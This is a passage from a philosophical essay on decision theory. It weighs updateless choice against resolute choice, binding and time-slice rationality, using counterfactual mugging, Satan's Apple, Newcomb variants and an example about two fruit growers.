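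Another participant objected that the question makes no sense, because you cannot choose anything if Omega already knows what you will do. But someone could build the set-up on a computer, with a program in Omega's role that perfectly simulates other programs, and see which methods of choosing earn more. A program that compares its options and returns the best one is still making a selection, even if another program has already run the same comparison. The problem also doesn't require perfect prediction, since Omega need only be right slightly more than half the time.

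### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong eventually found a different argument for taking into account the coin result that didn't occur. He and another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, independently proposed the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a symmetric version of the case. In LessWrong's description, Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

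| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If you treat what you would have done on tails as fixed, paying costs you $100 and changes nothing else, so you refuse. You would have refused on tails for the same reason, so you get nothing. The heads and tails versions of you are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of you whichever way the coin lands.

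In Nesov's case, you can defend refusing to pay by pointing out that, once the coin has landed tails, paying leaves you worse off. In the symmetric case, always refusing leaves you worse off than always paying, however the coin lands. So what you would have done in a situation that never arose can affect how well you do in the actual one.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, also by Leong, sharpens this point. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would do on the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you how the coin landed, explains the rules and asks for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope, and if it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. One commenter answered that he had nothing to fear, because his counterpart on the other side of the coin did not exist and so could never refuse. But the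 envelope does exist, and another commenter pointed out that the first had just said he would have refused, so he should expect to find that prediction inside. To address a separate worry that paying might encourage threats, Leong stipulated that nobody will ever know what you did and that Omega will not do anything like this again.

A causal reasoner can still refuse to pay the dollar, even though she can predict that she will do badly, because nothing she does now can change what is in the envelope. She would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same kind of reason.

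A critic of the original argument accepted that you should pay in the symmetric case but denied that anything follows from this about Nesov's. If you decide the same way on heads as on tails, paying on one result is evidence that you would also have paid on the other. If paying on heads raises the probability that you would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point, you can expect to gain more than the $100 it costs. You would receive the $10,000 in the branch you are actually in, so you can update on heads, care only about what happens on heads, and still have a reason to pay.

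Leong agreed that paying in the symmetric case does not commit someone to paying in Nesov's. He suggested weakening the connection between the two choices by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that you could not simply infer one choice from the other. This is unlikely to help, because even on tails a connection of just over two percentage points would justify paying. If there were no connection, the critic would lose their reason for paying, and a defender of paying would have to appeal to the value of the whole policy, as in Nesov's case.

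In Nesov's game, no connection between your choices can make paying worthwhile once the coin has landed tails. Omega then offers no prize, so the best you can do is keep your $100. Paying may be excellent evidence that you would have won $10,000 on heads, but you already know the coin landed tails. LessWrong calls cases such as Newcomb's problem all-upside, because updateless choice does better in the situation the agent is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the benefit goes to another possible self.

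A single rule leads an agent to pay in the symmetric case and refuse in Nesov's. The agent does whatever it can expect to turn out best in its actual branch, counting everything there that depends on how it decides. Leong thought it would be unprincipled to take the other branch into account in the symmetric case and ignore it in Nesov's, but this rule gives both results. Under this rule, Ana should also keep her fruit in May, when Ben is about to move abroad.

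## The policy as a commitment that binds later selves

Unlike the person who meets Omega, Ana made a plan. On an openly diachronic reading of updateless choice, she should give Ben the fruit because she adopted a policy in March and her later self ought to act on it. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have all argued that an earlier plan can make it rational for an agent to do something she would not favour if she considered her options afresh. They were not writing about updateless decision theory, and they disagree about what gives a plan this authority.

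### What gives a plan its authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a common test case, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, and by the afternoon drinking it can only make you ill. Since you know this now, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it.

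McClennen's answer is resolute choice, in which an agent drinks the toxin because she planned to and did well to plan it. In his view, being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, and someone who always picks the act that best serves her concerns never gets the million. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that carrying out an earlier commitment depends on more basic capacities, including memory, so the agent must have adopted the plan and still remember it.

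McClennen also looks for a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) objects that a bargain needs parties who can respond to each other, and the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks the deal. The bargain is also harder to defend in Ana's case than in the toxin puzzle, where the afternoon self is already a million dollars richer because of the resolve. Ana in May has gained nothing, because the plan would have benefited her only if her own trees had frozen.

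Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a case from Hume that is much like Ana's. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone. The first farmer's crops will be ready in a week and the second's in two. The second will help only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. The first is a poor liar, cares nothing for his neighbour, and is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once he has been helped, helping in return would only make him worse off.

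If the first farmer always does whatever will make his life go best from that point on, he knows he will not return the help, so he cannot sincerely offer to, and he harvests alone. The best course he can choose as a whole is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. Giving the assurance and breaking it would be better still, but he cannot choose that, because to be sincere he must intend to keep his word. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should return the help because doing so is part of the best course he could choose. The farmer must treat this as a better reason than the gain from refusing. If he expected it to stop outweighing that gain after the harvest, he again could not sincerely give the assurance.

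For Gauthier, a plan's authority comes from the merits of the whole course of action, and the farmer must have given his assurance earlier. But Gauthier also holds that it is never rational for an agent to act on an intention if she expects this to leave her worse off than if she had never formed it. The farmer passes this test because he is still better off helping in return than harvesting alone, and the toxin drinker passes it too. Ana fails it because in May she can expect 80 if she gives, and she would have had 100 if she had never made a plan. So a theory on which earlier commitments have authority can still require her to keep the fruit.

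Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that having good reason to form an intention does not make it rational to act on it. Gauthier's case leaves room for this objection because the farmer can give a sincere assurance only if he believes that he will have sufficient reason to honour it, and a belief can benefit him even if it is false.

Bratman's theory starts from the role of plans in organising complicated activities. People settle matters in advance, which would not help if they reopened every question at every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that there is general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. He also thinks that a planner should consider how she will see matters at the end. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement can foresee that she will regret it.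 Ana can foresee no such regret if she keeps the fruit, because she will finish the season with 100 instead of 80.

In his 2017 paper, Bratman considers someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party but knows that by evening he will judge it better to drink more. Bratman doubts that the resolve alone can override the evening judgement. He adds that, at the party, the person may also care about governing his own life over time. If so, sticking to the resolve serves an end he has at that time, although his other ends may outweigh it. The same end can explain why Sartre's young man, who cannot rank staying with his mother against joining the Free French, should not drop his first decision merely because the other option is also defensible.

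On this account, a plan's authority comes from an end the person has now, but he must have made the plan, or he would have nothing to continue. If Ana has such an end, it gives her a reason in May that her figures of 80 and 100 leave out, and she does not need an updateless rule to justify the gift. If she lacks it, Bratman's explanation gives her no reason to follow her plan. Her case also differs importantly from his examples, because the drinker's evaluation shifts under temptation and the young man cannot compare his options, whereas Ana's values are stable and her options are easy to compare.

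### Satan's Apple

Commitment can also look valuable when an agent's values and evidence stay the same. In one of several puzzles about infinitely many choices in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004), Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. In the version in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Satan makes his offers faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes.

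Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece will not affect what she does about the others. When Satan offers the first piece, she can reason that she will take either finitely many of the rest or infinitely many. If finitely many, the first piece gives her an extra 1/2 at no risk. If infinitely many, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. So she takes it. The same reasoning applies to piece n, which adds 1/2ⁿ whatever else she does, and she ends up with

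(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9.

Refusing everything would have given her 0, so she is nine units worse off. Taking the first ten pieces and then stopping would have given her about 0.999. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats this as a discontinuity at infinity. Each additional piece brings Eve closer to 1, but taking all of them leaves her far below that limit.

Like the two labelled copies of Dai's agent, Eve does badly because she chooses each part of a policy separately. Updating does not cause her loss, since she learns nothing surprising along the way.

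Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve had to decide about all the pieces at once, she could choose to take some large finite number. No finite number is best, since one more piece is always better, but many are good. Taking piece 1 is better whatever she does about the others, but it does not follow that she should choose a combination that includes it. That inference is valid for finitely many options, where some combination has to be best, but it can fail for infinitely many.

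When the offers come one at a time, their answer depends on what Eve can control. If she can bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no more, she should do that or something similar. If she thinks her choice about the first piece would cause her to make the same choice about all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she can neither bind nor influence her later choices, they hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million does not help if she can revise it, because the next piece will still be worth taking.

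To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece with only her interests at heart. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Every adviser reasons well, but Eve still loses the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues refuse to add a norm under which the sequence is irrational even though each choice in it is rational, because people face individual decisions at particular times and such a norm could not motivate any of those decisions. They attribute Eve's loss to her inability to bind herself.

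She would need a great deal of that power. Jamie Dreier pointed out that even an independent chance of lapsing as small as one in ten million at each offer would make it practically certain that she lapsed infinitely often.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham calls the general claim behind this diagnosis the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a decision theory. Arntzenius and colleagues never state the principle outright, but they confirmed to Meacham that it captures their position.

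An agent's ability to bind herself could mean that she has extra acts available, each leading directly to the outcome that some plan would have produced, or that she has extra willpower, so that she always does what she has planned. Meacham argues that the principle has to concern extra acts. Willpower would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory, by which he means maximising expected utility at each choice. If she plans only what the theory recommends, she ends up where she would have anyway. If she plans something else and carries it out, she is no longer following the theory. Resolute choice involves carrying out such plans, so it is a rival to standard decision theory and not just a useful skill for those who accept it.

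The principle would also excuse some bad results that do involve new information. Meacham takes an example from earlier work by Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. If you are an evidential reasoner, you bet on the Red Sox whatever you hear, because that bet wins more if you will win and loses less if you will lose. You can therefore expect to lose $7 over the series, whereas betting on the Yankees every time would have an expected gain of $7. If you could bind yourself before the predictor spoke, you would choose the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle the expected loss does not count against evidential decision theory.

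Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. A version of Satan's Apple in which Eve can bind herself is a different decision problem, because she has more acts to choose from. A theory's good answer to that problem does not make up for a bad answer to the original one. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody thinks a theory can ignore its bad results for agents who lack it.

He accepts the weaker claim that a theory is not at fault for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't protect the standard theory, because other rules do avoid the result. One is his own rule, which roughly tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen offer others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's view that some problems of this general kind do not require a plan. Someone who browses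 the web while she has a memo to write must stop in time, but not at a moment she fixed beforehand. She is permitted to do something other than what is best at a given moment, and she only has to use that permission often enough. Eve would have to use a similar permission for all but finitely many of Satan's offers.

Meacham's objection succeeds against the Binding Principle as a general excuse, but it is less clear how much it supports any alternative. Meacham allows that standard decision theory may be the most plausible view overall, with Eve's expulsion as one of its drawbacks. Arntzenius and colleagues could also give up the principle and keep the example of the advisers, where things go badly although nobody has reasoned badly. Whether Eve's case is different depends on whether her successive choices are subject to a standard that does not apply to a group's choices, and Hedden would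 deny that they are.

### Dynamic consistency as a premise

A defender of updateless choice could argue from dynamic consistency, without making claims about the authority of plans. On this argument, if an agent may rationally choose a plan, she may rationally carry it out. Ana could rationally choose in March to give if spared, so she may rationally give in May.

But dynamic consistency requires only that her two judgements agree. Ana could also make them agree by excluding, in March, every plan that she would not judge best when the time came to carry it out. She would then expect 50 instead of 65, but she would be consistent. Lim and Park's repair for clinical trials worked this way. Bratman likewise holds that a norm of rational planning requires a planner to suppose that carrying out her plan will be permissible when the time comes. If it will not be rational for Ana to give in May,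 this norm counts against planning in March to give. To reach the updateless conclusion, a defender needs the further premise that the earlier judgement takes priority.

It is also doubtful that plans and acts must agree. Causal reasoners defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know it will leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences, which says you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off. He then describes a case in which causal decision theory violates the sequential principle, and concludes that causal reasoners have lost their motivation for the original one.

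*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Ahmed's case, Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that you will toss the coin, but not how it will land. The coin rows below give averages over heads and tails.

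| Plan | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet right | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet wrong | $125 | $25 |

In Ahmed's version, which has no coin, you choose your boxes and then bet on whether the predictor was right about your choice. Because the predictor is reliable, you should bet that it was right. Expecting to bet that way, you might take one box, for an expected $125. But whatever the prediction was, you would get $50 more by taking two boxes and betting that it was wrong. If you instead take two boxes and bet that the prediction was right, you would get $50 more, again whatever the prediction was, by taking one box and betting that it was wrong. Either way, you violate the sequential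 principle.

Schwarz replies that you can control only your present choice and should treat your future acts like those of another agent. You can't bring about the better combination by yourself at either stage, any more than one player in a prisoner's dilemma can.

With the coin available, dynamic consistency fails as well. Schwarz favours a version of causal decision theory on which you may choose an option only if it still looks best once you are confident that you will choose it. If several options pass this test, you should choose the best of them. If you choose a whole plan at once, the only one that passes is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If you make the two choices separately, you can take one box, bet that the prediction was right, and expect $125. So you could not rationally carry out the only plan you could rationally choose,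 and you do better without it. You should therefore decline to bind yourself here, even though Arntzenius and colleagues say that rational people should welcome the capacity to do so.

The example depends on a predictor who responds to how much control you have over your later choices, and on a particular version of causal decision theory. Schwarz shows that on a more permissive version, which lets you choose any option that passes the test, you can rationally carry out any plan you could rationally choose, except perhaps in some unusual cases. Ahmed could also count the example as further evidence against causal decision theory. Still, you get no relevant news between the two choices and your desires stay the same, so conditions favour dynamic consistency more than they do for Ana, who learns which slope froze. Someone who treats dynamic consistency as a basic requirement in her case assumes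 that choices at different times have to fit together, and so already relies on a diachronic norm.

### When nobody made a plan

An adopted plan can settle a choice that a ranking of policies leaves open. In Satan's Apple, wherever Eve might stop, stopping at some later point would be better, so no policy ranks highest. Meacham notes that his own rule permits Eve to stop at some point, whereas the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop at a particular point if she committed to it beforehand.

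This advantage depends on Ana having made the commitment. Meacham's rule, like Dai's, requires no plan, willpower or foresight, which he says distinguishes it from the other three theories. If Ana had decided in March to keep everything, the updateless rule would still favour giving, but resolute choice would not.

Resolute choice and updateless decision theory also differ in counterfactual mugging. A resolute agent who never made a relevant plan, like the one switched on after the toss, has no plan to carry out. A defender of resolute choice could say that she should follow the plan she would have adopted. But then her reason to pay is that the policy would have been best by some set of probabilities, and it no longer matters whether she ever committed to it.

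## The time-slice case against acting on an earlier standpoint

If plans have no authority of their own, Ana can appeal only to the merits of the policy. Time-slice theorists deny that these merits give her a reason in May. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Ana's options in May are the decisions she can make in May.
2. A policy that also covers other times and other branches is not among those decisions.
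3. She ought to rank her options by the beliefs and values she has in May.
4. So the fact that a policy is best by the prior gives her no reason in May to do what it prescribes.

The premises about options come from Hedden's *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013) and his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). DiGiovanni uses the same reasoning to argue directly against updateless theories.

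### Options as decisions

One can calculate an expected utility for any proposition, including that somebody cured cancer two weeks ago. But nobody ought to bring that about now, because it is not an option for anyone. Hedden therefore thinks decision theory needs an account of what counts as an option. He is interested in what a person ought to do given how she takes the world to be. He expects this "ought" to guide her choices, give others a basis for criticising them, and help others predict what she will do if she is rational.

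Hedden argues that a person's options must be things she is able to do, believes she is able to do, and shares as options with anyone who has the same beliefs and desires. In his example, a hiker named Jane reaches a fast-flowing creek. Fording it would be best, and she could do it, but she seriously doubts that she can, so it would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Jane has a double with the same beliefs and desires who faces a similar creek and cannot get across. If options depended on physical ability, the two would have different options, but neither could tell from her own point of view which set she had. Hedden's solution, which he calls options-as-decisions, is that a person's options at a time are all and only the decisions she can make at that time.

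The view matters most when someone doubts that she will follow through on a decision. Suppose a professor is invited to write an article. Accepting and then writing it would be best, but she believes that if she accepts, she will procrastinate and never write it, which would be worse than declining. Hedden holds that she ought to decline, and rejects the also tempting claim that she ought to accept and write. All she can do today is make a decision, and she believes that any decision that involves accepting will end badly. Others may criticise her for being weak-willed, but not for declining.

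Ana is in a similar position in March. Deciding to give if spared is worth 65 to her only if she carries out the decision. If she expects to reconsider in May, she cannot count on that value. On Bratman's account of intention, which Hedden uses as an example, she cannot even make a decision that she believes she will not carry out.

### Predictable losses

Philosophers often argue that certain preferences are irrational because someone who acts on them will foreseeably end up worse off than she needed to be. Hedden adapts an example from Derek Parfit, in which a Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist at 20 but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by the time he inherits $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to send $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to make the donation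 he can make then, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

The nobleman's case is a prisoner's dilemma between his young and old time-slices. When two prisoners both defect, few would conclude that either of them, or the pair, was irrational, and Hedden takes the same view of the two time-slices. An opponent might argue that the nobleman ought to make each donation but ought not to make both, so his preferences make it impossible for him to do everything he ought. This assumes that "ought" applies to the pair of donations as well as to each one. If options are decisions, "ought" doesn't apply to the pair, and we have to ask what he decided at each age and what he believed.

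Perhaps at 20 he correctly believed that he would carry out whatever he decided, but he decided only to sign the contract and left the later donation open. That was irrational, since he could have decided to support the left and never the right. Or perhaps he did decide this and expected to stick to it, but changed his mind at 60. Each decision was then rational given his beliefs and preferences at the time, and he lost out because he was wrong about what he would do later. Both decisions can also be rational if he believed all along that he could not control his older self.

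Hedden allows that some such preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay for a series of swaps that leaves her with the pies she started with. He suggests that she is irrational because she cannot have more reason to want each pie than the next in such a cycle. She has this fault at any moment when she holds all three preferences, even if nobody ever offers her a swap.

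Keeping the fruit is not a loss of this kind, because Ana in May prefers having 100 to having followed her plan. But her change of standpoint can lead to one. Suppose that in March a notary offers her, for a fee of 5, a contract that compels her to give if spared. Signing seems worth 65 − 5 = 60, against 50 for keeping everything, so she signs. Ben knows, but Ana does not, that in May the notary will sell her a release for 10. If Ben's slope freezes, she buys the release to save 20 and finishes with 100 − 5 − 10 = 85. If her own slope freezes, Ben does not help, because he has foreseen that she would buy the release, and she finishes with −5. She loses either way, since she would have had 100 or 0 if she had ignored the notary.

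On Hedden's view, Ana made two rational decisions and lost because she misjudged the contract's effect. If she had known about the release, she would have had no reason to sign. DiGiovanni likewise points out that an earlier self can turn down an attractive offer because she predicts what her later self will do.

Behaviour like this still often looks foolish, and Doody tries to explain why it would look that way even if no norm binds an agent across time. He compares two game shows. In the first, you slightly prefer a beach holiday to skiing, so you put a $50 voucher in the beach box. A moment later you find that you prefer skiing, and you take the skiing box, which has no voucher. In the second, you slightly prefer a ranch holiday to a cruise, and a die roll has given the ranch a five-in-six chance of being in box B. You put the voucher in B, learn that the ranch is in A, and take A. You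 forgo $50 in both shows, but only the first choice seems irrational.

Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. In the first show, you could have hidden your change of heart by taking the beach holiday, but in the second you could not have hidden your bad luck. If he is right, people who find the first choice irrational are responding to a desire they have at the time. Ana's case is more like the second show, because she too has learned something about the world. Nobody else knows about her plan, so she has no reputation to protect.

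### Intentions and commitments

LessWrong presents updateless decision theory as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, which it compares to impatience. Some people value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but barely mind the extra week when both rewards are a year away. DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires an agent to agree with itself across time. In his view, the agent before receiving evidence and the agent afterward are two decision-makers who mostly share their values but have no privileged epistemic standpoint in common. The earlier one may try to influence the later one, but the later one should do whatever is best from her own perspective.

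DiGiovanni's main example is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. On Monday, before seeing them, she resolves to take only the box that may hold $1 million. On Tuesday she sees the million in that box and $1,000 in the other. He thinks she should have bound herself on Monday if she could, and time-slice rationality already supports that without an updateless theory. But an intention alone does not oblige her on Tuesday, just as one person's support for a social norm does not oblige everyone else to follow it.

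One might object that some time always passes between deciding and acting, so following through on intentions must be part of making any decision. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant changes during the delay, or else the intention itself determines what the agent does, leaving her nothing to decide. The Tuesday case is different because the agent has new information and still has a decision to make.

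People can get their future selves to do things they won't want to do, such as going to the gym or keeping a friend's secret. DiGiovanni thinks this works because the later self comes to see the options differently. Once someone has set out for the gym, turning back feels like a waste, and once she has promised to keep a secret, she would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine working himself up so much that he would feel worse about taking both boxes than about taking one when they are open in front of him.

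He also considers the objection that Tuesday's agent wants the million as much as Monday's did. She does, but she is certain what the boxes contain, and nothing she decides can make the million more likely to be there. If she finds the million missing, he would blame Monday's agent for being unable to bind her.

Joe Carlsmith, in a passage that DiGiovanni discusses, raises a related doubt about Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him there. Carlsmith would gladly set up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay in the city, so he asks why he shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who wants you to live as much as you do, meets you and the driver after you arrive. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. You are already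 safe, so she has no reason to do it. This comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. To match the original case, he must have rescued you because he predicted that she would burn the money. Her refusal is then less obviously right, although burning the money still cannot make you any safer.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* is more optimistic about intentions. Brains are physical systems, and thinking can change what they do later, as when someone tells herself to get up early and then does. The essay tests this on a case adapted from Will MacAskill. You must choose between a box with a live bomb visible inside and a box that will cover your home in glitter. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the glitter, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Beforehand, it looked best to be someone who would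 take the first box, since that almost guaranteed the box would be empty. In the essay's version, a committed agent reaches for the glitter, finds that she cannot take it, and burns to death.

If she cannot take the glitter, she has bound herself, and DiGiovanni would agree that she has nothing left to decide. If she can take it, her earlier commitment does not explain why she should burn. The essay describes the study of such commitments as the study of how to force our future selves to be irrational, which nearly concedes this point, though its author does not ultimately accept that framing.

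### When it pays to become updateless

DiGiovanni accepts that Monday's agent might do well to convince herself that updateless choice is rational, even if it is not. He treats time-slice rationality as a standard for success, and someone can sometimes meet a standard better by not believing in it. Suppose Ana could take a pill in March that would make her updateless, and Ben could see that it had worked. The pill would raise her prospects from 50 to 65, so she should be willing to pay up to 15 for it. This shows only that it would be good in March for Ana to become someone who gives in May.

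DiGiovanni worries that people will rely on this justification where it no longer applies. His first example comes from anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own existence and place in the world. Some people defend anthropic views by appeal to updateless choice or to sure losses, even when there was never an earlier self who wanted to bind the agent. DiGiovanni remarks that he was never a self in a void, not yet knowing whether he would exist, so no such self could have gained by committing him to anything. The agent switched on after Omega's toss also has no earlier self. Another example is logical updatelessness, which extends the updateless approach to what an agent knows through reasoning alone.

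In the remaining example, someone mistakes an intention for a commitment. She passes up what is best for her now, but because she could have decided otherwise, she does not get the benefits that a real commitment would bring. Suppose Ana's resolve does not convince Ben, but she gives him the fruit anyway. Her policy is then worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 = 40, which is less than the 50 she would get by keeping everything.

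The warning is sound for predictors like this, but an agent can still get the benefits even if she could have decided otherwise. Ben, who is trying to judge what Ana will do, may correctly foresee that she will give even though she remains free not to. The benefits depend on whether her intentions are reliable and whether he can tell. The two cases without an earlier self are more damaging to the instrumental justification. They mean that a general defence of updateless choice cannot rest on the benefits to an earlier self, though they do not refute updateless choice itself.

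### What counts as winning

A defender might say that Tuesday's agent will leave the $1,000 because she will recognise that doing so is rational. DiGiovanni answers that rationality is supposed to be about winning, and that by her own standards she wins by taking both boxes. Monday's agent would win if the predictor expected one-boxing. He sees no independent justification for measuring success from any perspective except the choosing agent's.

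The talk of winning comes from a LessWrong slogan, the title of the post *Rationality is Systematized Winning*. One commenter there conceded that rational people cannot expect to win consistently when the world is non-randomly unfair to them, and a critic could describe Newcomb's predictor that way. *Rationality and Winning* denies that actual success is a strong measure of rationality, and refers instead to the standards of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) go further in *Winning isn't enough*, arguing that the idea of winning offers very little guidance. They argue that, without further substantive principles, any account of what it means to perform systematically better under uncertainty either counts a very wide range of decisions as rational or sets an objective unconnected with what the agent ultimately values.

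In the cases discussed so far, people can agree on all the payoffs and still disagree about who wins:

| Sense of winning | Ana, after Ben's slope freezes | Newcomb's problem with open boxes | Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average by the prior | Giving (65 to 50) | Leaving the $1,000 ($990,000 to $11,000, if the predictor is 99% reliable) | Always paying ($9,900 to $0) |
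| Most in the branch that occurs | Keeping (100 to 80) | Leaving the $1,000 (usually $1 million to $1,000) | Always paying ($9,900 to $0) |
| Best act by present probabilities | Keeping | Taking both boxes | Paying, if the agent counts it as good enough evidence about her other choice |

An updateless theorist can appeal to actual payoffs in the open-box problem, where updateless agents usually end up richer. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* defends the word "winning" in this way, pointing out that an algorithm's overall behavior can influence whether it faces a given situation. But Ana's willingness to give doesn't affect which slope freezes, and in the branch that occurs it leaves her with less. To say that she wins by giving, the updateless theorist must switch to the average payoff weighted by the prior, and a time-slice theorist has no reason to accept that as the measure of Ana's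 success in May.

Even avoiding sure losses is not a fully neutral standard. In the same discussion, a reader asked about an agent who has a range of probabilities instead of precise ones and makes a new plan at every step. Another participant replied that to avoid such losses in general, she must also rule out options that are dominated from her prior perspective, if she cares about diachronic norms. The philosopher Samuel Fullhart argues more broadly that a theory can lead people to avoidable outcomes that are bad by its own aims and still be consistent, guide action, and serve as a standard for criticism. So if agents who update do badly against predictors, that is a drawback of updating, but showing that updating is irrational requires more argument.

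### Which premise to deny

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, rejects the view that options are decisions. For any person, there could be someone else in exactly the same mental state who is about to be killed by a bus she hasn't seen. She has no time to complete a decision, so on this view she has no options. If people in the same mental state must have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world, and he identifies them with complete combinations of the small bodily and mental movements an agent can make next.

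He thinks this defeats the wider project of explaining rationality by mental states alone, but it gives little support to updateless choice. On his account, Ana's options in May still include handing over the fruit and keeping it, but not anything she would have done had her own trees frozen. He lets options extend further into the future when an agent is resolute enough and conditions are stable. But that depends on what she can do from now on, and it gives no authority to what she thought in March.

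A more promising reply is that Ana is choosing a policy in May, which contradicts premise 2. DiGiovanni says this reply begs the question, because the policy is best only under a prior on which something Ana now knows is uncertain. Schwarz's notion of a choosable plan raises another difficulty, because a plan can be choosable without being an option in the problem the agent faces.

But Hedden allows that an agent can decide on a sequence of acts. He doubts that there is a principled line between an act and a sequence, since buying groceries already consists of leaving the house, walking to the shop and filling a basket. So Ana might decide in May on a policy of giving if spared and accepting help otherwise. By her May beliefs, this policy is worth 80, the same as deciding to give, and she still does better by keeping the fruit.

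Allowing policies as options can help with coordination. If one of Dai's two labelled copies decides on "A for copy 1, B for copy 2" and believes that the other will decide the same, it can expect the prize without ignoring anything it knows. Ana's problem is different, because Dai's 2009 rule recommends giving even though she chooses only an output for her current situation. The rule does so because it still counts the branch in which her own trees froze, so the dispute about her case is over premise 3.

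An updateless theorist can accept that what Ana ought to do in May depends only on her mental state in May, and still deny that she must rank her options by her updated probabilities. Ana now gives probability 1 to the frost having hit Ben's slope, but she can also judge now that, leaving the news aside, each slope had an equal chance of being hit. Meacham answers the charge that his rule relies on outdated credences by appealing to priors the agent has at present. Hedden believes in a single rational ur-prior, which suggests a standpoint that all of Ana's time-slices share, although he uses it to say what she should believe given all her evidence. This reply is harder to make for someone who defines updateless choice as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to.

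One can also accept the ranking by updated probabilities but dispute what Ana values. If she cares in May about how she would have fared had her own trees frozen, giving may be best by her present beliefs and values. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggests a third position, in which the agent counts the effects of her decision procedure wherever it operates but ignores branches she knows did not occur. Under this position, Ana would keep the fruit.

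Only the reply from present priors preserves updateless choice without adding to what Ana cares about. Its defenders don't need to appeal to March, but they have to explain why, when she decides about the fruit, she should set aside news that she accepts and would rely on for almost any other purpose.

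## The policy as a judgement from priors held now

If Ana still has in May the standards by which giving was the better policy, she can defend the gift without appealing to March. She could use the rule Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, which he introduces as an example of a rule that keeps Eve in the Garden even when Eve cannot bind herself.

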